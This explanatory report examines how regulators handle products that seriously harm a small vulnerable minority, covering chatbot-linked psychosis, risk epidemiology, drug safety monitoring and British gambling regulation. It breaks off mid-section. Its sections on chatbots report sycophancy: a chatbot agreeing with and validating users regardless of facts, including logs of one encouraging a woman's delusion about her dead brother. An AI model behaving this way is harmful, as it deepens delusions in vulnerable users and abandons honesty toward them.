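# Governing technologies whose harms fall on a small vulnerable minority of users

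## What does it mean for a product to harm only a few of its users?

Some products are safe for most users but seriously harm a few. A medicine that helps thousands of patients may damage the liver of one, and some gamblers lose their homes although most lose only small sums. Regulators of medicines and gambling have dealt with this pattern for decades, and courts and lawmakers are now addressing it for social media. It has also become an urgent problem for AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language. Doctors, relatives and journalists have described chatbot users who developed delusions, mania or suicidal thoughts during periods of heavy use, or whose existing illness got worse. The term "chatbot-linked psychiatric harm" covers all such cases, whether or not the chatbot caused them.

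A product that harms only a small share of its users can still harm many people. If a chatbot with a billion users seriously harmed 1 in 5,000 of them, that would be 200,000 people. Yet if those cases were spread evenly, about nine in ten people who each know 500 users would not know anyone who had been harmed, so the product would look safe to them.

### Counting a rare harm

Epidemiologists distinguish prevalence from incidence. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time or during a given period. Just under 1 in 200 Australian adults has a psychotic illness in any 12 months, according to Better Health Channel, the Victorian government's health information site. Incidence is the rate at which new cases arise. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop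 psychosis each year. The Australian figure is several times larger mainly because it includes people who fell ill in earlier years. Prevalence depends on how long an illness lasts as well as how often it starts, as *Measures of Risk*, a training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explains. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure is a prevalence, so it can include people who were ill before they first used ChatGPT.

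Absolute risk is a person's chance of harm over a stated period. In one study that CDC uses as an example, people who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at a rate of 0.57 per 1,000 a year. Relative risk divides that rate by the rate among people without the exposure. Nonsmokers died of lung cancer at a rate of 0.07 per 1,000 a year, so the light smokers' risk was about eight times as high. Attributable risk is the part of the risk among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. For the light smokers, it was 0.57 minus 0.07, or 0.50 per 1,000 a year, which is about 88% of their lung cancer deaths.

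A high relative risk does not always mean many victims. *Measuring Risk in Epidemiology*, a University of Washington course from the Northwest Center for Public Health Practice, describes a 1956 study of British doctors in which heavy smokers were 24 times as likely as nonsmokers to die of lung cancer and only 1.4 times as likely to die of heart disease. But heart disease was so much more common to begin with that ending smoking would have prevented more deaths from heart disease than from lung cancer.

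Attributable risk is usually the hardest of these measures to obtain because it depends on what would have happened without the product. At NIMH's rates, a billion chatbot users who resembled the general population would have between 150,000 and a million new cases of psychosis a year even if chatbots had no effect. Comparing users with non-users would show how many cases chatbots caused only if the groups were otherwise alike, and people who talk to a chatbot through the night may well differ from people who do not.

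### Psychosis, mania and sycophancy

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. According to NIMH, its typical symptoms are hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that others do not) and delusions (false beliefs, such as that people on television are sending the viewer special messages). Psychosis can be part of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression. Lack of sleep, certain prescription medicines and drug misuse can also bring it on, and some people have an episode without ever being diagnosed with a lasting disorder.

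Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and raised energy. The clinical definition in Lenihan, Ruble and Jamison's *Mania* requires it to last at least a week, unless the person needs to go to hospital. People in a manic episode sleep little and talk fast, and their thoughts race. Milder episodes can feel good and productive. NIMH's *Bipolar Disorder* warns that the person may not feel anything is wrong, while family and friends notice the change.

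Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, trace it to the way developers tune their models towards answers that users find helpful and satisfying, partly by training on people's ratings. Most users get a slightly too agreeable assistant, but someone who has begun to suspect that the neighbours are spies may get hours of agreement, with no friend or doctor in the conversation to object. "AI psychosis" is the popular name, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with chatbot use. The published accounts feature delusions far more often than hallucinations. Chatbot use may bring on the illness, but Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people into intensive use, which then makes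 the illness worse.

### Lasting and passing vulnerability

An at-risk user is someone whose chance of serious harm from a product is well above the average user's. Some people are at risk for years, such as those diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and, more loosely, those between their late teens and mid-20s, when psychosis often begins. Others are at risk for a few weeks, after a death in the family or several sleepless nights, or during an unrecognised first episode of illness.

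One American case shows how these can overlap. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness came to believe, after long sessions with a chatbot, that she could communicate with her dead brother. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief and reassuring her that she was not crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. According to Augustin and colleagues, she later relapsed after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and returned to the chatbot. Because these factors occurred together, the case cannot show which mattered most. A check for past psychosis would not have flagged her before her first episode.

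Augustin and colleagues borrow a distinction between two ways a chatbot may act: as an "amplifier", worsening symptoms a person already has, or as a "catalyst", when new symptoms emerge in someone previously healthy. A safeguard that depends on a psychiatric diagnosis would help little in catalyst cases. It would also miss many amplifier cases because, according to NIMH, people commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before they receive treatment. When vulnerability is temporary, membership of the at-risk group keeps changing, so any list of at-risk users starts to go out of date as soon as it is made.

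### Rose's two strategies

*Sick individuals and sick populations*, by the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), is the classic treatment of whether prevention should concentrate on the people in most danger or on everyone. It separates two questions that doctors tended to merge: why one person falls ill when another does not, and why one population has much more of a disease than another. The answers can differ. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing sick people with healthy ones would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the two groups would differ only in susceptibility. Similarly, if all users of a chatbot met the same sycophantic design, comparing harmed users with unharmed ones would show who was susceptible but not what effect the design had.

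Each question has its own prevention strategy. The high-risk strategy is to find susceptible individuals and protect them. For a consumer product, this means a targeted measure, a safeguard only for users identified as at risk. The population strategy is to lower the risk of the whole population. For a product, this means a universal measure, such as a design change or a general limit, that applies to every user.

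Rose saw advantages in the high-risk strategy because the help suits the person who gets it, and that person has a reason to accept it. When his team screened about 20,000 London civil servants and offered counselling to smokers with other signs of heart or lung risk, an impressive number of the men quit. But the strategy is weak at predicting who will fall ill. In a British heart disease project, the men in the highest-risk category, with both risk factors and early signs of disease, made up 2% of participants. Over five years, 22% of them had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men, yet they accounted for only 12% of the heart attacks.

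The population strategy can prevent more illness, but it does little for each person who takes part, since most of them were never going to fall ill. Rose called this the prevention paradox. Participants have little reason to put up with inconvenience, and even a small side effect can cancel the gain. In a large trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about 1 in 1,000 patients a year. Rose therefore asked for stronger evidence of safety when prevention adds something new, such as a drug, than when it removes an unnatural exposure, such as cigarette smoke.

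Writers also use "prevention paradox", as *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* does, to mean that most cases of a condition may come from the many people at low or moderate risk rather than the few at high risk. Rose illustrated this with Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over had by far the highest chance of having a child with the condition, but they accounted for about 1% of births and 13% of cases. Mothers under 30, each with a chance below 1 in 1,000, accounted for about half of cases.

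The two senses are easy to confuse, but only the first holds for almost any universal measure against a rare harm. The second is a factual claim about where the cases fall, and it can be false. Researchers dispute it for gambling. It is far from true for lung cancer among the British civil servants Marmot describes in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, where 95% of the lung cancer deaths occurred in smokers, even though most smokers did not die of the disease. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a comparison of anti-smoking programmes, points out that the best strategy depends on how risk is distributed and how far anyone can reduce it.

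### Where the cases fall

Suppose a product has a million users, and 1% of them, or 10,000 people, are at high risk, each with a 5% chance of serious harm per year. Whether the harm falls mainly on this group depends on the risk that the other 990,000 face.

| | Harm widely spread | Harm concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among 10,000 high-risk users (5% a year) | 500 | 500 |
| Yearly risk for each of the other 990,000 users | 0.1% | 0.01% |
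| Cases among those other users | 990 | 99 |
| All cases | 1,490 | 599 |
| Share of cases in the high-risk minority | 34% | 83% |

In the first column, a high-risk user is 50 times as likely to be harmed as an ordinary user, yet a programme aimed only at high-risk users would miss two-thirds of the cases. In the second column, it could reach most of them. High-risk users account for half the cases when the ordinary user's risk is about 0.05% a year, or 1 in 2,000.

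The better safeguard can differ between the two columns. A targeted measure that halved the danger for every high-risk user would prevent 250 cases in either column. A universal measure that cut everyone's risk by a fifth would prevent 298 cases in the first column, more than the targeted measure, but only about 120 in the second. The universal measure would also burden many more people who gain nothing from it. Even in the first column, about 3,400 users would have to accept the change for each case prevented, compared with 40 for the targeted measure.

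All this assumes that someone can find the high-risk users, which psychiatry has struggled to do. Several countries run clinics for people with mild early symptoms that may precede psychosis. Ajnakina, Morgan and colleagues (2017), in *Only a small proportion of patients with first episode psychosis*, found that just 4.1% of first-episode patients in south London had been in contact with such a clinic beforehand. If a targeted safeguard found the same share of the high-risk users in the second column, it could prevent at most about 20 of the 599 cases.

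Murray, David and Ajnakina (2021), in *Prevention of psychosis*, concluded that prevention should turn to exposures across the whole population, starting with high-potency cannabis. They cite an estimate that if it disappeared, about 12% of first episodes across 11 European sites, and 30% in London, would be prevented. van der Gaag, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Staging Model in Psychosis and Preventive Interventions*, draw a different lesson. They cite evidence that 78.3% of patients go through a period of early symptoms, and argue that the failure is in finding these people in time. A clinic in Melbourne had already seen 13.7% of first-episode patients. They add that doctors treat high blood pressure even though most heart attacks happen to people without it, and they would combine population-wide prevention with early detection. Rose thought the two approaches seldom competed, though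 he gave priority to removing the causes that act on everyone.

A count of cases can also mislead about how concentrated the harm is if it includes illness that would have happened anyway. Suppose 4% of the high-risk users would have fallen ill each year without the product. Only 100 of their 500 cases would then be attributable to it. If the product caused all 99 cases among the other users in the second column, the minority's share of the harm it caused would fall from 83% to about half.

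So researchers have to measure the concentration of harm for each product, and cannot infer it from the fact that some users are much more fragile than others. Measuring it requires a large number of users. Researchers who followed 10,000 ordinary users for a year would expect ten cases if the first column were true and one if the second were.

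## How do medicine regulators find and contain a harm that strikes few patients?

Medicines go on sale before anyone knows all of their rare side effects. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third of them (71) received a boxed warning, prompted a safety alert or were withdrawn from the market, at a median of 4.2 years after approval. Psychiatric drugs had one of the higher rates of these events. Regulators therefore keep monitoring medicines after approval to find, assess and prevent adverse effects, a practice called pharmacovigilance.

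### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 in every 1,000 patients who take it. Each patient then has a 99.9% chance of avoiding that harm, so a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 patients has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of recording no cases.

If none of the n patients in a trial suffers a harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. That limit is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of all n patients avoiding the harm, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3. A trial of 3,000 patients without a case can therefore exclude only risks above about 1 in 1,000. Excluding risks above 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 patients without a case.

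The limit is much looser for a vulnerable minority. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug safety staff, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 1% of patients are at high risk, a trial of 3,000 will include about 30 of them, and if none of those 30 is harmed, the upper limit on their risk is about 10%. Even if the drug harmed 1 in 20 such patients, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the 30 would be harmed.

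Many trials do not include even those 30. Omachonu and colleagues cite evidence that most patients treated for depression in an ordinary outpatient practice would not have qualified for a typical antidepressant trial. Companies usually exclude people with active suicidal thoughts to limit their legal and medical liability, according to *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026). A trial can also miss harms because it ends after a few weeks or because nobody asked about them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers, advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to check how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked.

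The rule of three is less useful for illnesses that people also develop without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But it expected about 16 liver problems in a group of that size, so it added a comparison group. Psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts raise the same difficulty.

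### Spontaneous reports and signals

After a medicine is approved, the first sign of harm often comes from a spontaneous report, sent by a patient, relative or professional who suspects that the medicine is to blame. Britain has collected such reports since 1964 through the Yellow Card scheme, which was set up after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects and is now run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In the United States, patients and doctors can report through the MedWatch programme, and manufacturers must forward the reports they receive. These reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) until March 2026, when the FDA began replacing it with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single database that also covers vaccines and other products. The new system does not change the FDA's requirements for submitting reports,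 according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

Regulators deliberately ask for little proof. In *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), the European Medicines Agency asks people to report a suspected side effect even if they are unsure the medicine caused it. Omachonu and colleagues note that one of the main reasons health professionals don't report side effects is that they are reluctant to do so without certainty.

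One report seldom proves anything, so analysts use disproportionality analysis to look for events that are reported unusually often with a particular drug. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about one drug, of which 20 mention mania, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 200 mention mania. Mania accounts for 2% of the first drug's reports and 0.2% of the rest, so the ratio is 10. The reporting odds ratio divides 20/980 by 200/99,800 and gives 10.2. Some other measures reduce false alarms by pulling results based on only a few reports towards no effect.

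A ratio of 10 is a signal, meaning information strong enough to investigate but not to prove cause. It does not mean that the drug makes mania ten times as likely. The ratio compares reports with other reports, so it can change a great deal while the true risk stays the same:

| What happens | Mania reports for the drug | Mania reports for all other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 20 of 1,000 | 200 of 100,000 | 10 |
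| Doctors blame the patient's illness for half of the drug's cases and do not report them | 10 of 990 | 200 of 100,000 | 5 |
| News coverage triples the reports of mania with the drug | 60 of 1,040 | 200 of 100,000 | 29 |
| News coverage of a different drug brings in 800 more reports of mania | 20 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 100,800 | 2 |

Omachonu and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. If reporting were equally poor for every drug and every event, the ratio would stay at 10, because both sides of the comparison would shrink by the same proportion. But psychiatric harms may go unreported more often than others. When a patient with a known mental illness develops a new symptom, doctors may attribute it to the illness, and stigma keeps some patients from seeking care. Omachonu and colleagues found no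 study that had measured how much these problems reduce reporting.

A large reporting ratio can be hard to interpret, as it was for esketamine, a nasal spray for treatment-resistant depression. Researchers examined 962 cases from its first year on the market and found a reporting odds ratio of 24 for suicidal thoughts, but people with severe depression often have such thoughts without the drug. When the researchers compared esketamine with venlafaxine, another antidepressant, the signals for suicide attempts and suicide deaths disappeared, but the signal for suicidal and self-injurious thoughts remained. The ratio for dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings, was above 1,600, but it is inflated because the drug's safety programme specifically asks for reports of dissociation.

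Spontaneous reports also don't show how many people took a medicine, because nobody reports taking it without trouble. Twenty reports could come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million. Regulatory guidance therefore advises against using reporting rates to state how common a side effect is. For a side effect that never appeared in the trials, it recommends the rule of three, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule divides three by the number of trial patients to estimate an upper limit for the risk. This can make the harm look more common than it is. If the trials had 3,000 patients, a true risk of 1 in 100,000 might appear as 1 in 1,000.

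### Checking a signal and acting on it

To find out whether a signal reflects a real risk, researchers need to know how many people took the drug and how often the harm occurred in a comparable group. The FDA's Sentinel System searches insurance claims and health records for this information. Insurers and health systems keep the records, run standard searches and send back only totals. Researchers can use Sentinel to follow patients for years and to count how many people took a drug, which spontaneous reports don't show.

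Insurance claims are better for detecting liver failure than suicidal thoughts, because they list diagnoses and prescriptions but few symptoms. The patients who took a drug may also have been more ill than those who did not, a problem researchers call confounding by indication. Dawson and Pies consider it perhaps the hardest problem in research on antidepressants and suicide, since doctors give the drugs to people who are already at higher risk. Researchers can reduce it by comparing two drugs for the same illness, or by comparing periods on and off the drug in the same person. A randomised trial avoids it if the trial is large enough and admits the right patients.

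Closer study sometimes fails to confirm a suspected risk. In January 2026 the FDA asked companies to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts from the labels of certain weight-loss drugs known as GLP-1 receptor agonists, after a review found no increased risk (Patient Care Online, *FDA Requests Removal of Suicidal Ideation Warning From GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Labeling*, 2026).

When a risk looks real, the FDA can order new studies or change the label. Its most prominent label warning is the boxed warning, often called a "black box". For a few drugs, it imposes a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a programme of extra conditions on supply. For example, patients can get esketamine only in certified healthcare settings. The last resort is to withdraw the drug from the market.

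Regulators choose among these by asking whether a drug's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms for the patients who would take it. They may therefore accept a deadly side effect in a drug for severe illness that they would not accept in a remedy for mild headaches. Because the judgement is about a group, a drug can pass even though a few patients will lose far more than they gain. A good safeguard protects those few while the others keep the benefit. But safeguards can also deprive patients of treatment, and regulators have to count that as a harm too.

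### Clozapine: testing everyone repeatedly

Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. Experts generally consider it the most effective drug for the disease, and it lowers the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics do, according to The Medical Letter (2025), a bulletin for prescribers. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a loss of white blood cells that leaves patients vulnerable to fatal infections. Doctors cannot reliably predict who will develop it, but a blood test can detect the loss early enough for them to stop the drug.

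The REMS for clozapine made this test a condition of supply. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol. Patients had blood tests weekly at first, then every two weeks and later monthly, and the results went into a database that pharmacists could see (Powers Health, *FDA makes access to clozapine easier for patients with schizophrenia*, 2025). Pharmacists had to check the result before dispensing the drug.

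The FDA has since ended the programme. It stopped expecting people to take part on 24 February 2025 and formally removed the REMS on 13 June. The FDA (2025) based the decision partly on studies that covered 20 years of records, including work through Sentinel and with the Department of Veterans Affairs. These studies confirmed that the danger is greatest in the first months of treatment but never reaches zero. The FDA also found that doctors understood the risk much better than in 1989, when it approved the drug. Its advisers agreed in November 2024 that blood tests should continue but saw no need for the paperwork, and patients and carers testified that the programme was sometimes a barrier to getting the drug.

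So the FDA kept clozapine's boxed warning and the advice to test, but stopped enforcing the tests. This seems reasonable, because patients can become dangerously ill without the drug, and a missing test result could stop a pharmacist from dispensing it even to someone who had taken it safely for years. The risk now is that some doctors will let the tests lapse, and only later data can show how many do.

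### Abacavir: testing once, before the first dose

Doctors can identify patients who are vulnerable to the HIV drug abacavir before treatment starts. Roughly 5 to 8% of patients in early studies had what doctors diagnosed as an allergic reaction, usually within six weeks, with symptoms such as fever and rash. The reaction can kill a patient who stops the drug and then takes it again. Researchers traced it to a variant of HLA-B, a gene that helps the immune system recognise foreign material.

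Mallal, Phillips and colleagues tested the value of screening in PREDICT-1, a randomised trial of 1,956 patients (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). In one group, doctors tested patients for the variant and gave carriers a different drug. In the other, patients started abacavir without screening. Skin tests confirmed allergic reactions in 2.7% of the unscreened group and none of the screened group. Doctors relying on symptoms alone diagnosed reactions in 7.8% of the unscreened group and still diagnosed them in 3.4% of the screened group, because other causes can produce similar symptoms.

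About 5.6% of patients carried the variant, and close to half of the carriers who took abacavir had a confirmed reaction. Screening 1,000 patients would therefore keep about 56 off the drug, of whom about 27 would have reacted and 29 would not. Those 29 lose little, since other HIV drugs are available. There were no confirmed reactions among roughly 800 screened patients, but by the rule of three, the remaining risk could still be as high as about 1 in 270. In 2008, the FDA revised the drug's boxed warning to recommend screening.

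Abacavir is close to an ideal case for a targeted measure because every confirmed reaction in PREDICT-1 occurred in a carrier, whereas most of the heart attacks in Rose's example happened outside the highest-risk group. Few psychiatric harms have a comparable marker, and a patient's history is a much weaker predictor.

### Antidepressants: warning everyone who prescribes

Antidepressants pose a harder problem, because the suspected harm is also a symptom of the illness. A depressed teenager who develops suicidal thoughts in the third week of treatment may be reacting to the drug, or the depression may be getting worse. Omachonu and colleagues conclude that spontaneous reports alone could not have distinguished between these possibilities.

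British regulators acted first, advising in May 2003 against giving the antidepressant paroxetine to patients under 18 (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*). The FDA then gathered results from trials in young people, many of them unpublished. The trials had recorded suicidal events inconsistently, so a panel at Columbia University reclassified the events without knowing which patients had taken the drug.

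The FDA's October 2004 announcement, *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*, covered 24 trials of up to four months, with more than 4,400 patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. No patient died by suicide. The attributable risk was therefore about 2 percentage points, or 20 extra patients per 1,000. Half of the cases among treated patients would have happened without the drug, but nobody could tell which ones.

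Only one of the 24 trials showed a statistically significant difference by itself, so pooling was essential. The pooled relative risk was 1.95, which was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). *Tragic Unintended Consequence*, a 2026 Cato Institute article that calls for an end to the warning, wrongly describes the evidence before the FDA's advisers as lacking statistical significance.

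The trials could not settle whether the drugs affect the risk of suicide. No patient died by suicide, but if about half of the 4,400 patients took an antidepressant, the risk among them could still have been as high as roughly 1 in 730 over a few months, a limit far too high to be reassuring. Suicidal thoughts are also a poor guide to later suicide, as Dawson and Pies point out, and combining thoughts and attempts in one measure hides the difference between them. Spielmans and colleagues reply that suicidal thoughts do predict later attempts among adolescents. They add that trial patients saw clinicians often and that most trials excluded people who were already suicidal, so ordinary patients might fare worse.

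The FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning on antidepressants, according to The Carlat Report's *Antidepressants and Suicidal Ideation*, an interview with a psychiatrist about the hearings. The warning told doctors to weigh the risk against the patient's need for treatment, and to watch young patients closely for suicidal thoughts or unusual changes in behaviour. The FDA's announcement stressed watching them during the first few months and whenever the dose changed. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to young adults. Reviewers had found about five extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 patients aged 18 to 24, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*. The drugs lowered the risk in older adults.

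The argument for the warning is that it changes how a doctor interprets a patient's decline. In a reply quoted by the Cato Institute, the FDA argued that a doctor unaware of the reaction might mistake it for a sign of too little medicine and increase the dose.

Critics argue that the warning did more to discourage treatment than to improve monitoring. In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of the warning's effects and reviewed the 11 that met their standards for limiting bias. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less care for depression. After these reductions, suicide deaths rose markedly, as did poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide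 attempts. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that primary care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer cases of depression in children after the warning.

Spielmans and colleagues had already rejected much of the evidence for this view. One influential paper attributed a rise in youth suicides in 2004 to the warning, but the FDA did not issue it until October of that year. Another linked a fall in prescriptions to more suicide attempts, but the share of young people taking antidepressants had changed by less than one percentage point, and the paper used drug poisonings, a doubtful measure of attempts. Spielmans and colleagues also cite later American data in which prescriptions and youth suicides rose together. That comparison has the same weakness as the ones they criticise, because many other things changed in young people's lives over those years.

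Some people in this dispute are defending their own earlier work. Soumerai, Zhang and Lu worked on both the poisoning study and the review. Goodman chaired the committee that recommended the warning, then wrote a 2020 commentary with Storch on *Duty to Warn* that called the warning justified. Even so, they acknowledge that the data on its effects are mostly correlational.

Randomised trials showed that antidepressants raise the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in some young patients during the first months of treatment. Several studies also found that care for depression fell after the warnings, but it is much less certain whether that fall led to more deaths. If the warning kept 1,000 young people off antidepressants, then on the trial figures about 20 would avoid suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while all 1,000 would lose any benefit the drug might have given them. No test could identify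 those 20, so the warning had to reach every prescriber. Its overall effect depended on whether doctors responded by watching patients more closely or by treating fewer of them.

Regulators still use such warnings. In October, MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026) announced a boxed warning for the leaflets that come with all antidepressants in Britain, after patients and families complained that the existing information was unclear. Patients will also get a card with safety advice and, from 2027, a leaflet to discuss with their doctor. Alison Cave, the MHRA's chief safety officer, said in its press release that the aim was "not to discourage use". The American experience suggests that the agency should measure prescribing and monitoring from the start, to see whether the new warning discourages use anyway.

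### What the system relies on

These methods work partly because a medicine stays the same. A clozapine tablet contains the same drug now as in 1989, so the FDA could learn from 20 years of records. A chatbot's developer may replace the underlying model several times a year, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

Medicines also come in known doses. Pharmacy records show who received which drug, how much and when. Researchers can use them to calculate the rate of harm among patients who received a drug and to check whether harm follows a change of dose. For a chatbot, hours of use are a rough measure of dose, since an hour of help with a spreadsheet and an hour of talk about secret messages are very different exposures.

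Patients usually get these drugs through a prescriber, who has to order the abacavir test, read the blood count and decide whether a young patient's depression justifies the risk of an antidepressant. The prescriber can also notice when a patient gets worse and stop the treatment. Most people who use a chatbot have nobody in this role.

Manufacturers must pass on the reports of harm they receive, and the FDA can demand studies, restrict supply or take a drug off the market, so regulators do not have to rely on a company's goodwill. These powers also make it easier to approve a risky drug that some patients badly need. The FDA could allow clozapine despite its deadly side effect because it could require blood tests, and it could relax the rules once it had evidence that doctors knew how to use the drug.

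## How does gambling regulation protect the few players who are badly harmed?

Gamblers have no prescriber, but the company that takes their bets can see every bet they place with it, and British regulation relies on this. The Gambling Act 2005 makes it a crime to offer gambling without a licence from the Gambling Commission, which also writes codes of practice for operators. The Act's three objectives are to keep crime out of gambling, to keep it fair and open, and to protect children and other vulnerable people from harm or exploitation.

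The Act does not define "vulnerable". Under the Commission's guidance, the term includes people who gamble more than they want to or beyond their means, and people who cannot make balanced decisions about gambling, for example because of a mental illness. The Court of Appeal noted in *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025) that, besides protecting vulnerable people, Parliament wanted to modernise the law and recognise the economic benefits of safe gambling. Operators may therefore sell gambling to almost any adult, but they have to look out for the few who are coming to harm.

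### Counting people with gambling problems

Researchers usually measure gambling problems with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions about the past 12 months, such as how often a person has bet more than they could afford to lose, tried to win back losses or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. A score of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 means moderate risk, and 8 or more is the top band, often called problem gambling. Someone can reach the top band by answering "sometimes", which scores 1, to eight of the questions. The index is a screening tool, not a diagnosis, and it mixes symptoms of addiction with consequences such as money trouble.

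The latest official figures come from the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain (Annual Report 2025)*, which covers 20,775 adults. It found 2.4% of adults in the top band, 3.5% in the moderate band and 7.8% in the low band. The top band was 2.5% in the survey's first year and 2.7% in its second. *New GSGB data*, an article by the campaign charity Gambling with Lives, equated 2.7% with about 1.4 million people, which would make 2.4% about 1.2 million.

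Other official surveys give much lower figures. The Gambling Commission's *New research on gambling survey estimates* (2025) lists 0.3% from the 2021 Health Survey for England and 0.4% from a 2023/24 psychiatric survey. According to Focus Gaming News' *New NHS figures contrast with regulator's findings on problem gambling*, the 2024 health survey put the figure below 1%.

Most of this gap must come from the way the surveys are conducted. In the health surveys, people fill in the gambling questions themselves at home, with an interviewer and often other members of the household present. For its own survey, the Commission invites up to two adults at each randomly chosen address to answer online or on paper, without an interviewer. People may admit more in private, which would make the new survey more accurate. But gamblers may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey about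 gambling, which would make it less accurate.

Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues tested both explanations in *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling* (2025). They invited 6,745 members of a survey panel and randomly varied whether the invitation mentioned gambling, whether people answered online or to a telephone interviewer, and whether they saw an older or an updated list of gambling activities.

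Mentioning gambling did not change how many people took part, but the share who reported gambling in the past year was 4 percentage points higher. The share who scored 1 or more on the index was 1.8 points higher, but this difference could have been due to chance. The interviewer had a larger effect on that share, which was 4.4 points higher online than by telephone, an increase of almost 50%. The updated list made no significant difference to the scores.

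Both explanations therefore have some support, but the experiments cannot show how much of the gap each accounts for. The 50% increase is far smaller than the sixfold difference between 0.4% and 2.4%, and it applies to scores of 1 or more, not 8 or more. Sturgis and colleagues also point out that some panel members may not have read the invitation closely, which would hide part of its effect. Sturgis and Kuha (2022) had earlier compared eight surveys in *How survey mode affects estimates of the prevalence of gambling harm* and concluded that people with gambling problems were probably under-represented in face-to-face surveys and over-represented online. The true figure for the top band may therefore lie between the two estimates, anywhere from about 200,000 to 1.2 million adults.

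The range matters politically because a higher figure strengthens the case for tighter rules. Dan Waugh, an industry analyst, argued in SBC News (2026) that the survey over-samples gamblers, especially the most engaged. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, recommended in May 2025 that the Commission tell readers about the risk of overestimation. The Commission declined to add a warning and argued in its *Further response to Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) assessment* (2026) that the experiments had shown the risk to be smaller than first thought.

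In November 2026 the watchdog found that the Commission had met six of its nine recommendations, and it made a tenth (Bjoerck, 2026, *Gambling Commission 'stubbornly resisted' survey warnings says analyst*). Two weeks later the Commission published new quarterly results, warning that they may overestimate how many people gamble (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission GSGB*).

### Where the revenue comes from

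Operators' records show spending more clearly than surveys do. *Patterns of Play*, a study by the research institute NatCen with the economists David Forrest and Ian McHale, examined 139,152 online accounts at seven operators between July 2018 and June 2019. In online gaming (slots, casino games and bingo), the 20% of accounts that staked the most generated just over 90% of revenue.

In interim findings published by GambleAware, the charity that paid for the study, 85% of betting accounts spent less than £200 over the year. But the 5% of accounts with the highest losses produced at least 70% of operators' revenue from betting, and the same was true of slots, virtual casino games and live casino games. Part of this concentration is luck, since ranking accounts by their losses puts unlucky customers at the top. Some people also hold several accounts.

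Forrest and McHale later analysed a year of transactions by about 140,000 people in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (2024). They found that the top 10% of online gamblers supplied 79% of revenue and the top 5% just over two-thirds, according to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*.

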